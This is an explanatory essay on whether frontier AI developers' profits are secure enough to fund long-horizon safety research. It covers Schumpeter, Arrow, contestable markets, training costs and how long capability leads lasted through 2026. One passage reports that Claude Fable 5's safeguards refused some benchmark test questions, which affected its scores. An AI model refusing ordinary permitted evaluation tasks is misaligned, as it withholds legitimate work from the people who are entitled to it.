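# Competition among frontier AI developers and whether their profits are secure enough to fund slow safety research

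## The claim that secure profits pay for slow research

A frontier AI developer is a company whose best model is at or near the highest capability measured at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are examples. These companies compete to sell access to their models, and they also employ people who study how to make the models safe. Some of this research produces results within months. Long-horizon safety research, such as work on how a trained network arrives at its answers, may take years to produce anything usable, and it needs funding throughout that time even though it may earn its funder little.

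An old argument in economics suggests who might. Joseph Schumpeter, in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), held that firms with some shelter from competition can make long-range investments that firms under constant attack cannot. Some people hope that the same is true of AI safety, so that a developer with comfortable profits would do the slow work that a developer fighting for survival would drop. The argument runs as follows:

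1. Research that takes years needs patient money, meaning money that its provider will not call back or redirect before the results arrive.
2. Patient money comes from profits that rivals cannot take away.
3. Much of the research that would make advanced AI safe takes years.
4. Therefore safety research needs a developer with secure profits.

The conclusion follows only if nothing but protected profits can fund slow research, and governments, universities, donors and investors hoping for future returns could also fund it. The argument also concerns only what a developer can afford, and a rich company may spend its surplus on something else.

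### Rent, quasi-rent and sunk cost

The argument depends on a particular kind of profit called rent. Rent is profit above what is needed to keep capital and people in an activity, and here it means the profit a developer earns because it has few equal rivals. Quasi-rent is what a firm earns above its running costs, which may not cover the money it has already spent. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot recover by leaving the market.

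Suppose a developer spends $1 billion training a model, and over the model's commercial life its sales exceed its running costs by $600 million. That $600 million is quasi-rent. The developer is right to keep selling the model because the training cost is sunk, but it still loses $400 million overall. If sales had exceeded running costs by $1.5 billion, and investors required a $150 million return on the $1 billion, the remaining $350 million would have been rent. A company can therefore earn a healthy margin on every query and still have no money left for a ten-year project.

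Appropriability is how much of an innovation's value its maker can keep before others copy it. Kenneth Arrow, in *Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), gave the example of a metal that elaborate tests show to resist high heat. The tests benefit everyone who later uses the metal for its heat resistance, as well as any inventor who tries chemically related metals because of the result, but no workable patent law would let the tester charge them all. The developer of a published method for catching dangerous behaviour in AI models has the same problem, since rivals can use the method the next day.

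### Schumpeter's case for shelter

Schumpeter was attacking the textbook ideal of perfect competition, in which anyone can enter an industry and no firm earns more than its costs. He thought this ideal suited a world in which nothing new happens. If rivals could copy a new process on the day it first worked, the price would fall at once and the firm that had developed it would never get its money back. He concluded that perfectly free entry may therefore prevent any firm from entering a new field at all.

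Schumpeter compared long-range investing under rapid change to shooting at a blurred target that moves in jerks. In his account, firms make such investments only with some protection, such as a patent, a secret process or a long contract signed in advance. Where these fail, they may set prices that recover the investment quickly, or build spare capacity for use against rivals. He likened these practices to the brakes on a car, which allow the driver to go faster, though an economist who looks at a single moment sees only restriction. The main value of being a single seller, he wrote, is protection from market disorder and room for long-range planning, more than the temporary monopoly price. He also observed that a modern company sets up a research department as soon as it feels it can afford one.

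His example was the Aluminum Company of America. Between 1890 and 1929 the price of its basic product fell by about 88 per cent and its output rose from 30 to 103,400 metric tons, although its patent protection ended in 1909. This is good evidence that a sheltered firm can keep improving, but weaker evidence that shelter caused the improvement, because there was no American aluminium industry made up of small rivals to compare it with.

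Schumpeter did not think such shelter was safe, which is a difficulty for the safety argument. The competition that mattered to him came from new products and new technologies, and it threatened the existence of established firms as well as their margins. He thought the threat alone was enough to make a businessman with no rivals in his field feel he was competing. A monopoly position was "no cushion to sleep on", and a firm kept it only by alertness and energy. Outside the public utilities, he could hardly imagine a monopoly lasting without support from public authority.

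Schumpeter's account casts doubt on the premise that rivals cannot take away a large firm's profits. He argues that rivals have not taken them yet, and that the firm keeps them by spending to defend them. He describes a corporate research department whose members all know that their livelihood depends on devising improvements. A safety researcher with a ten-year project that will not lead to a product is in a different position, and nothing in Schumpeter's argument implies that the firm would protect that project when rivals next threatened its profits.

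Schumpeter did describe a calmer kind of rivalry. Many firms entered American car making after 1916, most had gone by 1925, and three survivors came to hold over 80 per cent of sales. They kept pace with one another and refrained from certain aggressive moves, though new competitors would have entered if they had failed to improve their cars. An AI industry like that might allow more slow research, but the car makers reached that position only after what he called a life and death struggle.

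Schumpeter also saw that much investment has no secure profit behind it, because a few spectacular successes attract capital. In the prosperous 1920s, about half of American corporations lost money, broke even, or earned too little to have justified the effort had anyone foreseen the result. Investors can therefore fund an unprofitable firm for years, as long as they keep hoping for a large return, and some of their money may reach slow research.

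### Arrow's reply

Arrow asked how much a firm gains from an invention, leaving aside whether it can afford one. He compared a competitive industry with a monopoly, using an invention that lowers the cost of making each unit from c to c′. In the competitive industry, firms sell at cost and an inventor charges them a royalty on each unit. In the monopoly, only the monopolist can invent. The monopolist's profit is P before the invention and P′ after it.

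If the saving is large, the inventor in the competitive industry can set a royalty that brings the price to the level a monopolist would choose, and collects P′. The monopolist would also earn P′, but it was already earning P, so its gain is only P′ − P. If the saving is small, the inventor cannot charge more than c − c′ per unit, because firms would go back to the old method, but it collects that royalty on the whole competitive output. The monopolist sells less than the competitive output, and Arrow proved that its gain is again smaller than the inventor's.

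Suppose, for example, that buyers take 100 − p units at a price of p, and each unit costs 60 to make. A monopolist maximizes profit by selling 20 units at 80, which earns it 400. An invention that cuts the cost to 10 would raise that profit to 2,025. An inventor serving a competitive industry would collect the full 2,025, but the monopolist would gain only 1,625 because it already had the 400. If the invention cut the cost only to 40, the inventor would collect 800 and the monopolist would gain 500.

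In Arrow's analysis, barriers to entry protect the monopolist. Arrow considered a temporary monopoly, won by an earlier innovation and open to challenge by new firms with innovations, to be closer to competition. By that test, a frontier developer that others can overtake is also closer to competition. The disincentive to innovate applies to a developer whose position is truly secure, which is the kind of developer the safety argument requires.

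Arrow's result has limits, and theory alone does not settle whether security encourages or discourages innovation. Arrow set aside the difficulty of protecting an invention from copiers. He granted that monopoly might help there, but the advantage would have to outweigh the disincentive. *Product Innovation Incentives* describes his result as applying to a secure monopolist with no fear of being beaten to a patentable process, and shows that his ranking of competition above monopoly can reverse when the innovation is a new product. Schmitz and Levine (2008), in *Monopoly and the Incentive to Innovate When Adoption Involves Switchover Disruptions*, acknowledge critiques in which more competition leads to less innovation, but offer a new reason to think monopolies innovate less.

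Whether secure profits encourage safety research probably depends on what the research is likely to find. If a result leads a developer to withdraw or restrict a profitable model, the developer loses existing profit, so Arrow's argument that existing profits weaken the incentive to innovate applies even more strongly. But research that prevents an accident protects existing profit, which makes it more valuable to a firm with more to lose.

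Arrow agreed with part of Schumpeter's case. Research is risky and nobody will insure it, but a large corporation can act as its own insurer by running many projects, each small relative to its revenue. A firm can have this advantage of size without being a monopoly. Arrow expected private firms to spend too little on research, and to fall furthest short on basic research, whose output is useful mainly to other researchers. Long-horizon safety research looks much like basic research in this respect. He proposed funding research through government or some other body that does not depend on profit, and he noted that most basic research already took place outside industry. If he was right, secure profits are the wrong source of funding for slow safety research.

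### Bell Labs

Bell Laboratories is the favourite example of slow research paid for by secure profits. It was founded in 1925 as the research arm of the Bell System, the regulated company that ran most of the American telephone network. According to the National Research Council's *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006), the money came from a levy on the service revenues of most of Bell's operating companies, approved by state regulators, and for almost six decades it was more than enough to fund open-ended research. Physics Today's *Resuscitating Industrial Research Without Monopoly Money* puts the share at a few pennies of every dollar that callers paid for toll calls. The laboratory produced the transistor, information theory and the solar cell, and its work in basic science won six Nobel prizes. When the break-up of 1984 exposed AT&T, the parent company, to competitors and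 falling prices, long-term research there began to shrink. Total research and development across the companies descended from Bell still rose from $3.2 billion in 1981 to $6 billion in 2001, which suggests that competition changed the kind of research more than the amount. The case fits the safety argument only in part, because regulators had made Bell's income secure, so the levy worked more like a tax than like a profit won in a market. The monopoly was also slow to use what its laboratory invented, and until the government intervened it forbade customers to attach other companies' equipment. An AI developer could likewise pay for good safety research and then not use it.

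### Contestable markets

Bell's rivals could not enter its market, whereas at the opposite extreme a rival can enter a market and leave it without loss. William Baumol's *Contestable Markets* (1982) summarised the theory of such markets, which he had developed with John Panzar and Robert Willig in a book published the same year. A market is perfectly contestable if entry is absolutely free and exit absolutely costless. Free entry means that a newcomer has no disadvantage in technique or perceived quality, and that it can judge its prospects by the prices the established firm charges before the newcomer enters. Costless exit means that the newcomer can recover what it spent on entering, apart from ordinary wear and tear.

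In such a market even a lone seller earns no more than a normal return. The reasoning is known as hit-and-run entry:

1. The lone seller charges more than its full cost and makes an economic profit.
2. A newcomer sets up with the same technique, and so at the same cost.
3. It offers a slightly lower price, takes the customers and still earns a profit.
4. If the established firm cuts its price in reply, the newcomer sells its equipment without loss and leaves with what it has made.
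5. Since the newcomer risks nothing, any profit, however brief, is worth a raid. The established firm can prevent raids only by leaving no profit to take.

The fourth step in this chain fails when entry involves sunk costs. Baumol and Lee (1991), in *Contestable Markets, Trade, and Development*, point out that entry is risky if a firm would lose part of its investment on leaving, and that the established firm can cut prices or advertise heavily before the newcomer is ready. Contracts signed with customers in advance can protect the newcomer. Without them, a company that must sink $1 billion in training a model will compare that sum with what it could earn after the incumbents have responded, and today's prices may be a poor guide to those earnings. Baumol regarded perfect contestability as a benchmark that real markets rarely if ever meet.

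Baumol noted that in a contestable market, any unnecessary cost invites entry, just as abnormal profit does. A safety programme is an unnecessary cost in this sense if customers do not value it enough to pay for it, and a rival without one could undercut the developer that has it. Baumol and Lee add that contestability does nothing to stop firms free-riding on other people's discoveries, so it does not guarantee enough spending on research.

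A market can be contestable even if its leader rarely changes. One company can serve it for decades because its low prices give nobody a reason to enter, and Baumol thought that a history without entry could be a sign of good behaviour. Leadership can also pass from firm to firm in a market that is very expensive to enter, and the number of changes doesn't show whether the firms are profitable. If each firm spends $1 billion training a model and earns $3 billion above running costs while it leads, all of them collect large rents, but if each earns $600 million, all of them lose money.

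Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj make a respectable case in *Old Moats for New Models* that AI developers will end up well protected from competition. Writing when GPT-4 was the leading model, they expected that secrecy and patents would not keep innovative rivals out for long. They still predicted a concentrated market, because established firms control things an entrant needs, including computing power, private data, user feedback, and safety and governance procedures. If they are right about safety procedures, some safety work helps to secure the profits that are supposed to pay for it, although procedures that reassure customers now are different from research that takes ten years to mature.

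### What "secure" can mean

Much depends, then, on what a developer would have to hold on to.

Security might mean a lasting capability lead, in which the developer's best model stays ahead of everyone else's. This is often what people mean by a safe position at the frontier, and it is the easiest kind of security to observe. But a lead doesn't guarantee profits, since the developer may spend more on staying ahead than customers will pay extra for a better model.

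Secure profit might mean a lasting margin over full cost, including the cost of training each model and its replacement. This sense is closest to Schumpeter's. A developer could have such a margin without leading if its customers stay for other reasons, and a leader could lack it if close rivals force its prices down.

Secure profits might also mean funding that continues even if a developer loses its lead or its profit margin shrinks. That funding could come from a levy like Bell's, an endowment, a parent company with another profitable business, or a binding commitment to a research budget. Slow research needs this kind of security most directly, and a developer can have it without beating its competitors, as long as whoever controls the arrangement leaves it in place.

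## Who can afford to enter the frontier

How safe a developer's profits are depends partly on how many other companies could build a comparable model. Training one costs so much that most companies cannot try. Two economists argued in 2023 that the market for the best models would tend towards monopoly, but a year later they described it as fiercely competitive.

### Why the costs favour few sellers

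Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, based their expectation on what foundation models cost. A foundation model is a large model trained on a vast body of data and then adapted to many uses. The developer first pays for the computing power, datasets and skilled staff needed for pre-training, and this cost is the same whether the model later has a thousand users or a hundred million. It may then pay a smaller amount to fine-tune the model for a particular task. After that, it pays a small amount per answer for inference, the computing that produces each answer.

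The more a developer sells, the less each sale has to contribute to the cost of training. Suppose training costs $1 billion and inference costs $5 per million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A developer that sells 100 trillion tokens must charge $15 per million to cover its costs, but a rival that sells 1,000 trillion can charge $6. The advantage of selling more shrinks as volumes grow, since a developer selling 10,000 trillion tokens would still have to charge $5.10. If the cost of training rose to $10 billion, the gap between the two larger sellers would widen, and they would have to charge $15 and $6.

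Vipra and Korinek concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, which means one firm can supply it more cheaply than several. They noted that a single producer would avoid the waste of training many similar models but would also gain power over its customers. They expected intense competition behind the frontier, because older chips and less specialised engineers are enough to build a weaker model. They also thought a monopoly might benefit safety, because developers under competitive pressure might release products sooner and spend less on safety research.

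In a revised paper, *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) pointed out that rising training costs reduce the number of developers a market of a given size can support, but that the market is growing too. They could not say which would grow faster. For example, if all developers together earn $6 billion above their running costs and each must spend $1 billion on training, six can break even. If training costs then grow 2.4-fold each year, after three years there is room for only three developers if earnings double each year, but eleven if earnings triple.

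Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that the cost of training frontier models has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite this figure in *Three theses on AI value capture*, while Korinek and Vipra cite an earlier estimate of about 3.1 for spending on computing. Epoch put the computing cost of Google's Gemini Ultra, trained in 2023, at $130 million. At those rates, a comparable frontier model would cost between $1.8 billion and $3.8 billion in 2026. This range is an extrapolation, and such estimates usually count only the final training run, not the trial runs before it.

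### Access to technique

Baumol's first condition was equal technique, and much of the technique behind frontier models is public. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in 2017. Azoulay and colleagues note that data scientists learn the underlying statistics and computer science at university. Researchers have also published scaling laws, which predict how a model's performance improves with the computing power used to train it, so a newcomer can estimate how well a model will perform before paying to train it. It can then use public rankings to show customers how good the model is.

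Some of the knowledge needed to build a frontier model is closer to a craft, and developers have become more secretive about it. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size and design, citing competition and safety. Azoulay and colleagues compare this kind of knowledge to early genetic engineering, where the science was open but for many years newcomers had to learn the methods by working alongside the pioneers. Engineers take such knowledge with them when they change employers, as when former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. A new company usually has to pay a premium to hire these engineers.

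Secrets also leak. In March 2023 the trained parameters of Meta's language model Llama appeared online about a week after Meta began accepting requests for access. Azoulay and colleagues report that by the end of that year, 30 per cent of the language models introduced by start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants.

Training data may be a more lasting disadvantage. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 finding that 79 per cent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that collect text from the web. Companies that gathered their text before such restrictions spread paid less for it than a newcomer would. Developers can generate artificial text instead, but that takes more computing power. A newcomer with enough money can therefore make up most of its disadvantage in technique, but Baumol required that it face no extra cost.

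### Costs that a departing company cannot recover

Chips and data centres partly meet the condition of costless exit because other companies can use them. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that rental prices in 2026 were rising even for Nvidia's older Hopper chips, so a company that quit then could probably have recovered a good share of its hardware spending. It could not have recovered the computing time already used for training, and its model would have lost value as rivals released better ones.

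Some developers have recovered part of their investors' money through deals with much larger companies. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, which had its own models, and paid the company $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra thought an important reason for these deals was that the market could support fewer and fewer developers. Investors got money back only because a larger company wanted the staff, and a new entrant cannot count on that when it commits its first billion dollars. The Inflection deal also drew attention from competition authorities as a possible takeover in disguise.

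### Entry while prices fall

A hit-and-run entrant also has to collect its profit before the established firms change their prices. The fastest entry Korinek and Vipra describe is xAI's. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and its model Grok-2 reached the top three of a widely used ranking within 17 months.

Established developers moved faster than that. In the twenty months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI issued seven updates and cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 per cent. A newcomer that had planned around the original price and then had to match the cut would have needed to sell more than twelve times as much for the same revenue. OpenAI also responded to rivals' improvements in quality. After Google took first place in the ranking in early August 2024, OpenAI soon released an update and regained it.

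The frontier therefore fails this condition. A newcomer has to commit its money long before it has anything to sell, and must then earn it back at whatever prices its rivals have set by then. Carlton (2005), in *Barriers To Entry*, argued that the usual idea of an entry barrier is too static for industries with sunk costs and uncertainty, and that the more relevant question is how fast entry will erode profits. That question also applies to funding safety research, since several companies could enter as quickly as xAI did over the course of a ten-year project.

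### Competition despite the costs

Korinek and Vipra took their ranking from LMSYS, which shows users two models' answers to the same request and asks which is better. If one model scores Δ points more than another, its chance of winning a comparison is 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). In November 2024 OpenAI's best model scored 1340, Google's 1303, xAI's 1290 and Anthropic's 1286, so OpenAI's model would beat Google's 55.3 per cent of the time and Anthropic's 57.7 per cent. For a buyer, the four were close substitutes, and all had been released or updated in the previous three months.

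Sixteen developers had by then overtaken the original GPT-4. (INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of the research for general readers, had counted 14 in October.) But the original GPT-4 scored only 1186, and by the same formula the leading model would have beaten it 71 per cent of the time. Most of the sixteen had passed only the frontier of early 2023, which is easier than reaching the latest one. The 2023 paper had said that computing costs at the existing level of performance would not keep newcomers out for long, and that the serious barrier would come with larger models.

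Korinek and Vipra described pricing as close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of interchangeable products undercut one another until the price only just covers running costs. No developer recovers its training costs at such prices, yet newcomers kept arriving. Korinek and Vipra attributed this to competition for future profits. In many digital platform markets, entrants lost heavily for years, each hoping to survive, until a shake-out left one or a few that began to earn monopoly rents.

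If AI follows that pattern, the competition of 2024 is compatible with the natural monopoly that Vipra and Korinek predicted. The number of competitors shows how many companies could raise the money to try, but it is much weaker evidence of how many will last. The comparison may not hold, though, because Facebook users gain when their friends join, while ChatGPT users gain little from other users. Conversations with users do provide training data, but they are not the main source of improvement, and a company that is behind can catch up if each additional batch of data helps less than the one before.

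Korinek and Vipra also identified an advantage that platforms lacked. A developer with the best model can use it to build the next one faster, and might keep extending its lead as long as progress does not become harder too quickly. This could turn a seemingly temporary lead into a lasting monopoly.

### Chips, power and distribution

Azoulay and colleagues expected established firms to control what they call complementary assets, the resources that turn an invention into something customers will pay for. Computing power is one such asset. In early 2024 Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year. At retail prices, those chips would cost about $10 billion, roughly 75 times Epoch's estimate of the cost of training Gemini Ultra. An entrant could avoid this expense by renting chips, but it would then depend on companies that may also be its competitors. Publishing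 a model's parameters does not give others the hardware to train its successor.

Distribution is another such asset. Google and Microsoft can make their own models the default in their browsers, and Meta can do the same in WhatsApp. Azoulay and colleagues expected newcomers to build applications on top of a few companies' models, much as independent programmers write apps for phones. They also thought that strict safety rules might strengthen the leading companies, as European privacy rules had increased concentration among providers of web services. They were more confident that there would be few winners than about which companies would win, and they allowed that the winners might include companies not yet founded.

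Evidence from 2026 supports part of their argument. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The brief also tracks an "economic frontier", which consists of the best models available at each price. Over three years, the number of developers on this frontier rose from two to eight, and a typical stay lasted only a few months. A cheap model of moderate ability can be on the frontier, so eight probably overstates the number of developers that could match the best model. Still, such rapid turnover would be unlikely if a few firms had closed the market.

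The same brief finds more concentration among suppliers. Nvidia had about 90 per cent of the market for AI chips in 2023, and three companies had 74 per cent of the cloud market. The brief warns that companies that supply computing power and also sell models could favour their own products. Such a company could weaken a rival developer without having a better model.

Chips became scarcer in 2026. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, say the main constraint is production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of the most advanced chips. AI chips took 9 per cent of the output of TSMC's N3 production process in 2025, and SemiAnalysis projected 60 per cent for 2026 and 90 per cent for 2027. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies have multi-year contracts with TSMC and with memory-chip makers, and a newcomer could not get similar ones in a reasonable time.

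According to Garicano and Saa-Requejo, TSMC and Nvidia ration their products instead of raising prices to match demand, because they want the market to grow. A company with a contract therefore gets computing power for much less than others would be willing to pay, while even a well-funded newcomer has to wait for an allocation or pay more elsewhere. Baumol's definition rules out this kind of disadvantage for entrants relative to incumbents.

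Electricity may add to the delay. The OECD brief lists power generation, grid connections and specialised data centres as possible sources of market power. According to the brief, companies that own such infrastructure are likely to cope better with energy shocks than smaller rivals. It also reports that the five largest American technology companies made capital investments of $400 billion in 2025 and were forecast to invest $660 billion in 2026. These sums also cover running models and ordinary cloud services, so they overstate the cost of entry, but a newcomer has to bid against these companies for the same equipment.

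### Entrants and laggards in 2026

Newcomers have still kept arriving, especially from China, where DeepSeek drew wide attention with a release in January 2025. Moonshot, whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent, makes the Kimi models, and Xiaomi, best known for its phones, has also released language models. Specialised newcomers from China and the United States are among the eight developers on the OECD's economic frontier. Matching the best models is harder than entering the market. Garicano and Saa-Requejo think a coalition of medium-sized powers could probably afford a shared model one or two tiers behind the frontier, but probably not one at the frontier.

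Staying near the frontier has been difficult even for rich companies. Meta came late to language models, and its first Llama was clearly behind the best models in early 2023. By November 2024, Llama 3.1 had brought Meta into the top ten developers on LMSYS. Meta then started again with a new line of models, beginning with Muse Spark in April 2026 (Axios, *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang*). That spring, Garicano and Saa-Requejo still judged that Meta and xAI were struggling to keep up despite almost unlimited resources.

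A developer effectively has to pay the cost of entry again with each generation of models. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare this to the history of EMI, the British company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI reinvested its scanner revenue to stay ahead of imitators. Its chief engineer won a Nobel prize for the invention in 1979, but by 1980 the company needed a rescue.

Korinek and Vipra wrote that xAI's rise showed how contestable the frontier was for someone willing to spend the necessary amounts. This is a looser use of "contestable" than Baumol's, because the few very well-funded companies competing for the lead each stand to lose billions if they fail. A developer can therefore earn rent for as long as potential rivals lack chips or doubt that they would recover their costs. High training costs do little to deter a company that doesn't need to recover them by selling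 models. Meta, for example, gave Llama away because its income came from advertising.

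## How long a capability lead lasts

A developer that trains a new model has to earn back the cost before customers switch to better models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the fullest record of how often the best model changes. Epoch AI produces it by combining the results of many tests into one score per model.

### How the index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Once every leading model scores close to 100 per cent, nobody can tell from the benchmark which is better. A single benchmark therefore can't compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026. The ECI uses more than 50 benchmarks, some much harder than others.

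Epoch AI assumes that each model has one underlying capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a, which describes how quickly scores rise with capability. The expected score follows a logistic curve:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with a capability of 150 should score 50 per cent, one at 160 should score 88 per cent, and one at 170 should score 98 per cent. The second ten points of capability raise the score much less than the first ten, so measuring them requires a harder benchmark. Epoch can estimate all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together because different models have been tested on many of the same benchmarks.

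The index's units are arbitrary, and Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150. When the index was new, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes in half of its attempts.

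The scores are uncertain for several reasons. A model can receive a score based on only four benchmarks. Developers report some of the results and may pick flattering ones, which Epoch tries to offset with its own tests and independent leaderboards. Developers can also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks. Because Epoch estimates all the scores together, new data can change the scores of old models.

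### How long models stay first

Jaeho Lee's study for Epoch AI, published in July 2026, measured how long each record-setting model kept the highest score. GPT-4 led for 352 days, from its release in March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. The longest lead since then was 98 days, held by OpenAI's o1, and the median for the 17 models that led after GPT-4 was about seven weeks.

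The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reported that the lead had "changed hands 17 times" and that competition had become much fiercer. But a model often loses first place to its own developer's next model. OpenAI's o3 led from April 2025 until OpenAI released o3-pro in June, and o3-pro led until OpenAI released GPT-5 in August.

Faster progress can also shorten a model's time at the top, even if the number of rivals stays the same. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Epoch AI finds that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since then. Among non-reasoning models, the highest score had risen by 6 points a year.

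### How long companies stay first

Counting by company gives a different result. The table below uses the scores Epoch published for 1 September 2026 and adds the models released that month. The margin is the gap in ECI points between the new leader and the model it overtook.

| Company | Took the lead | Days held | Margin | Models that led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | – | GPT-4 |
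| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | 0.3 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | 1.1 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | 1.2 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | 6.6 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 | 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | 2.4 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | 2.8 | Gemini 3 Pro |
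| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | 2.0 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 86 | 0.8 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.1 |
| OpenAI | 3 September 2026 | – | about 2 | GPT-6 Astra |

The lead passed from one company to another ten times, or twelve if Anthropic is counted as having led for part of 5 February 2026. On that day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. In the July scores, Opus 4.6 beat the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and GPT-5.3 Codex beat them both. The September scores put Opus 4.6 just below GPT-5.2 Pro, so on those scores the count is ten.

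Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held the lead since March 2023. Between the end of GPT-4's long lead and the arrival of Astra, OpenAI was first 72 per cent of the time, Anthropic 23 per cent and Google 5 per cent. The lead passed from one company to another four times between late February and mid-September 2024, but only six times in the following two years.

A developer's profits depend partly on whether its leading model is overtaken by its own next model or by a competitor's. When OpenAI replaced o3 with GPT-5, a customer who wanted the best model could stay with OpenAI, but Gemini 3 Pro gave that customer a reason to leave. Still, OpenAI needed four models to stay ahead for seven months in 2025, though two of them, o3-pro and GPT-5 Pro, were versions of existing models. A developer that stops releasing better models will soon lose its lead.

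The lead last changed hands quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 (9to5Mac, *Anthropic upgrades Claude with new Fable 5.1 model*), and OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra two days later (AFP, *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*). In mid-September, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry of Epoch AI scored Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164 on Epoch AI's index. By November, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra second on a competing index, so OpenAI may not have stayed first on every index.

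### How much the small margins show

Most of the margins in the table are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. In the September edition, Fable 5 scored 162.5 with a 90 per cent interval of 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 with an interval of 158.9 to 164.9, so the two can hardly be separated. The intervals also overlap at every other change of leader where Epoch gives them for both models. The large jump to o1-mini in September 2024 is much clearer, although Epoch gives no interval for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model o1-mini overtook, because its score is fixed.

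Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, and Gemini 3 Pro was probably better than GPT-5 Pro. But Lee's study counts any increase in the central estimate as a change of leader, and it acknowledges that several leads would be moderately longer if only statistically significant changes counted. GPT-4's lead is an extreme case, because Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. No model's whole interval was above GPT-4's until o1-mini and o1-preview came out 18 months after GPT-4. Most statisticians would use a less strict test, but this one shows how much the length of a lead depends on how its end is defined.

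Revisions have also changed the order of the models. In June 2026, according to ProPakistani, Epoch AI put Fable 5 one point above GPT-5.5 Pro. The data behind Epoch's July study put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, and by September Fable 5 was ahead again. If the July order is right, OpenAI led for 264 days from December 2025, and Anthropic took the lead only with Fable 5.1, two days before Astra. The lead would still have changed ten times.

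Google's second lead is a similar case. Epoch AI (2025) named Gemini 3 Pro the highest-scoring model that November, and its December scores still placed the model two points above GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released that month. Later editions put GPT-5.2 slightly ahead and the more powerful GPT-5.2 Pro further ahead. The 23-day length of Google's lead is therefore based on later scores, not those available at the time. The number of lead changes seems fairly reliable, more so than their dates.

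The median margin was about two points, or roughly seven weeks of progress at 14 points a year. By the rule of thumb from the index's launch, a two-point lead would let a model complete tasks that are about a third longer. This difference may matter to a customer with hard problems but go unnoticed by someone who wants help with an email.

### What one public score leaves out

The ECI can only rank models that evaluators can test. According to *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch AI's newsletter (2026), Anthropic announced in April that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, when selected partners were already using the model. Epoch's July data lists an early version of it without a score. Anthropic may therefore have had the most capable model some weeks before Fable 5 gave it the public lead. Most customers cannot buy an unreleased model, so the public lead is a better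 indicator of a developer's current sales. But a developer can use an unreleased model to build its next one, and Korinek and Vipra thought this advantage might make a lead permanent.

Fable 5 was difficult to score even after its release. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that the model's safeguards refused some test questions, and evaluators could either count a refusal as a failure or use an answer from the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Artificial Analysis used the older model's answers, which it needed for about 8 per cent of the tasks in its index. Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro were less than a point apart, so choices like this could decide which company appears to lead, and a safety measure can lower a model's rank.

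A single score also hides differences between fields. Epoch calculates separate scores for mathematics and software engineering on the same scale as the main index. Lee and Barry gave Astra a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 167. OpenAI nevertheless called Astra the best model for software engineering to date. A company choosing a coding assistant in September 2026 could reasonably have preferred Fable 5.1 even though OpenAI led the main index.

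Other indexes combine different tests and can produce a different order. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index after its release in July 2026, compared with 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The September ECI ranked Fable 5 above Opus 5. The three models were close on both indexes, which is more informative than their order.

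### Staying in the leading group

A developer can lose first place without falling far behind. The next table covers five American companies. It shows how many points each company's best released model was behind the leader on 1 September of each year, according to the September 2026 scores. The last column leaves out Fable 5.1, which appeared that day.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
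| OpenAI | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 5.6 | 0 |
| Google | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| xAI | no score yet | 3.1 | 6.3 |
| Meta | 1.0 | 17.0 | 7.3 |

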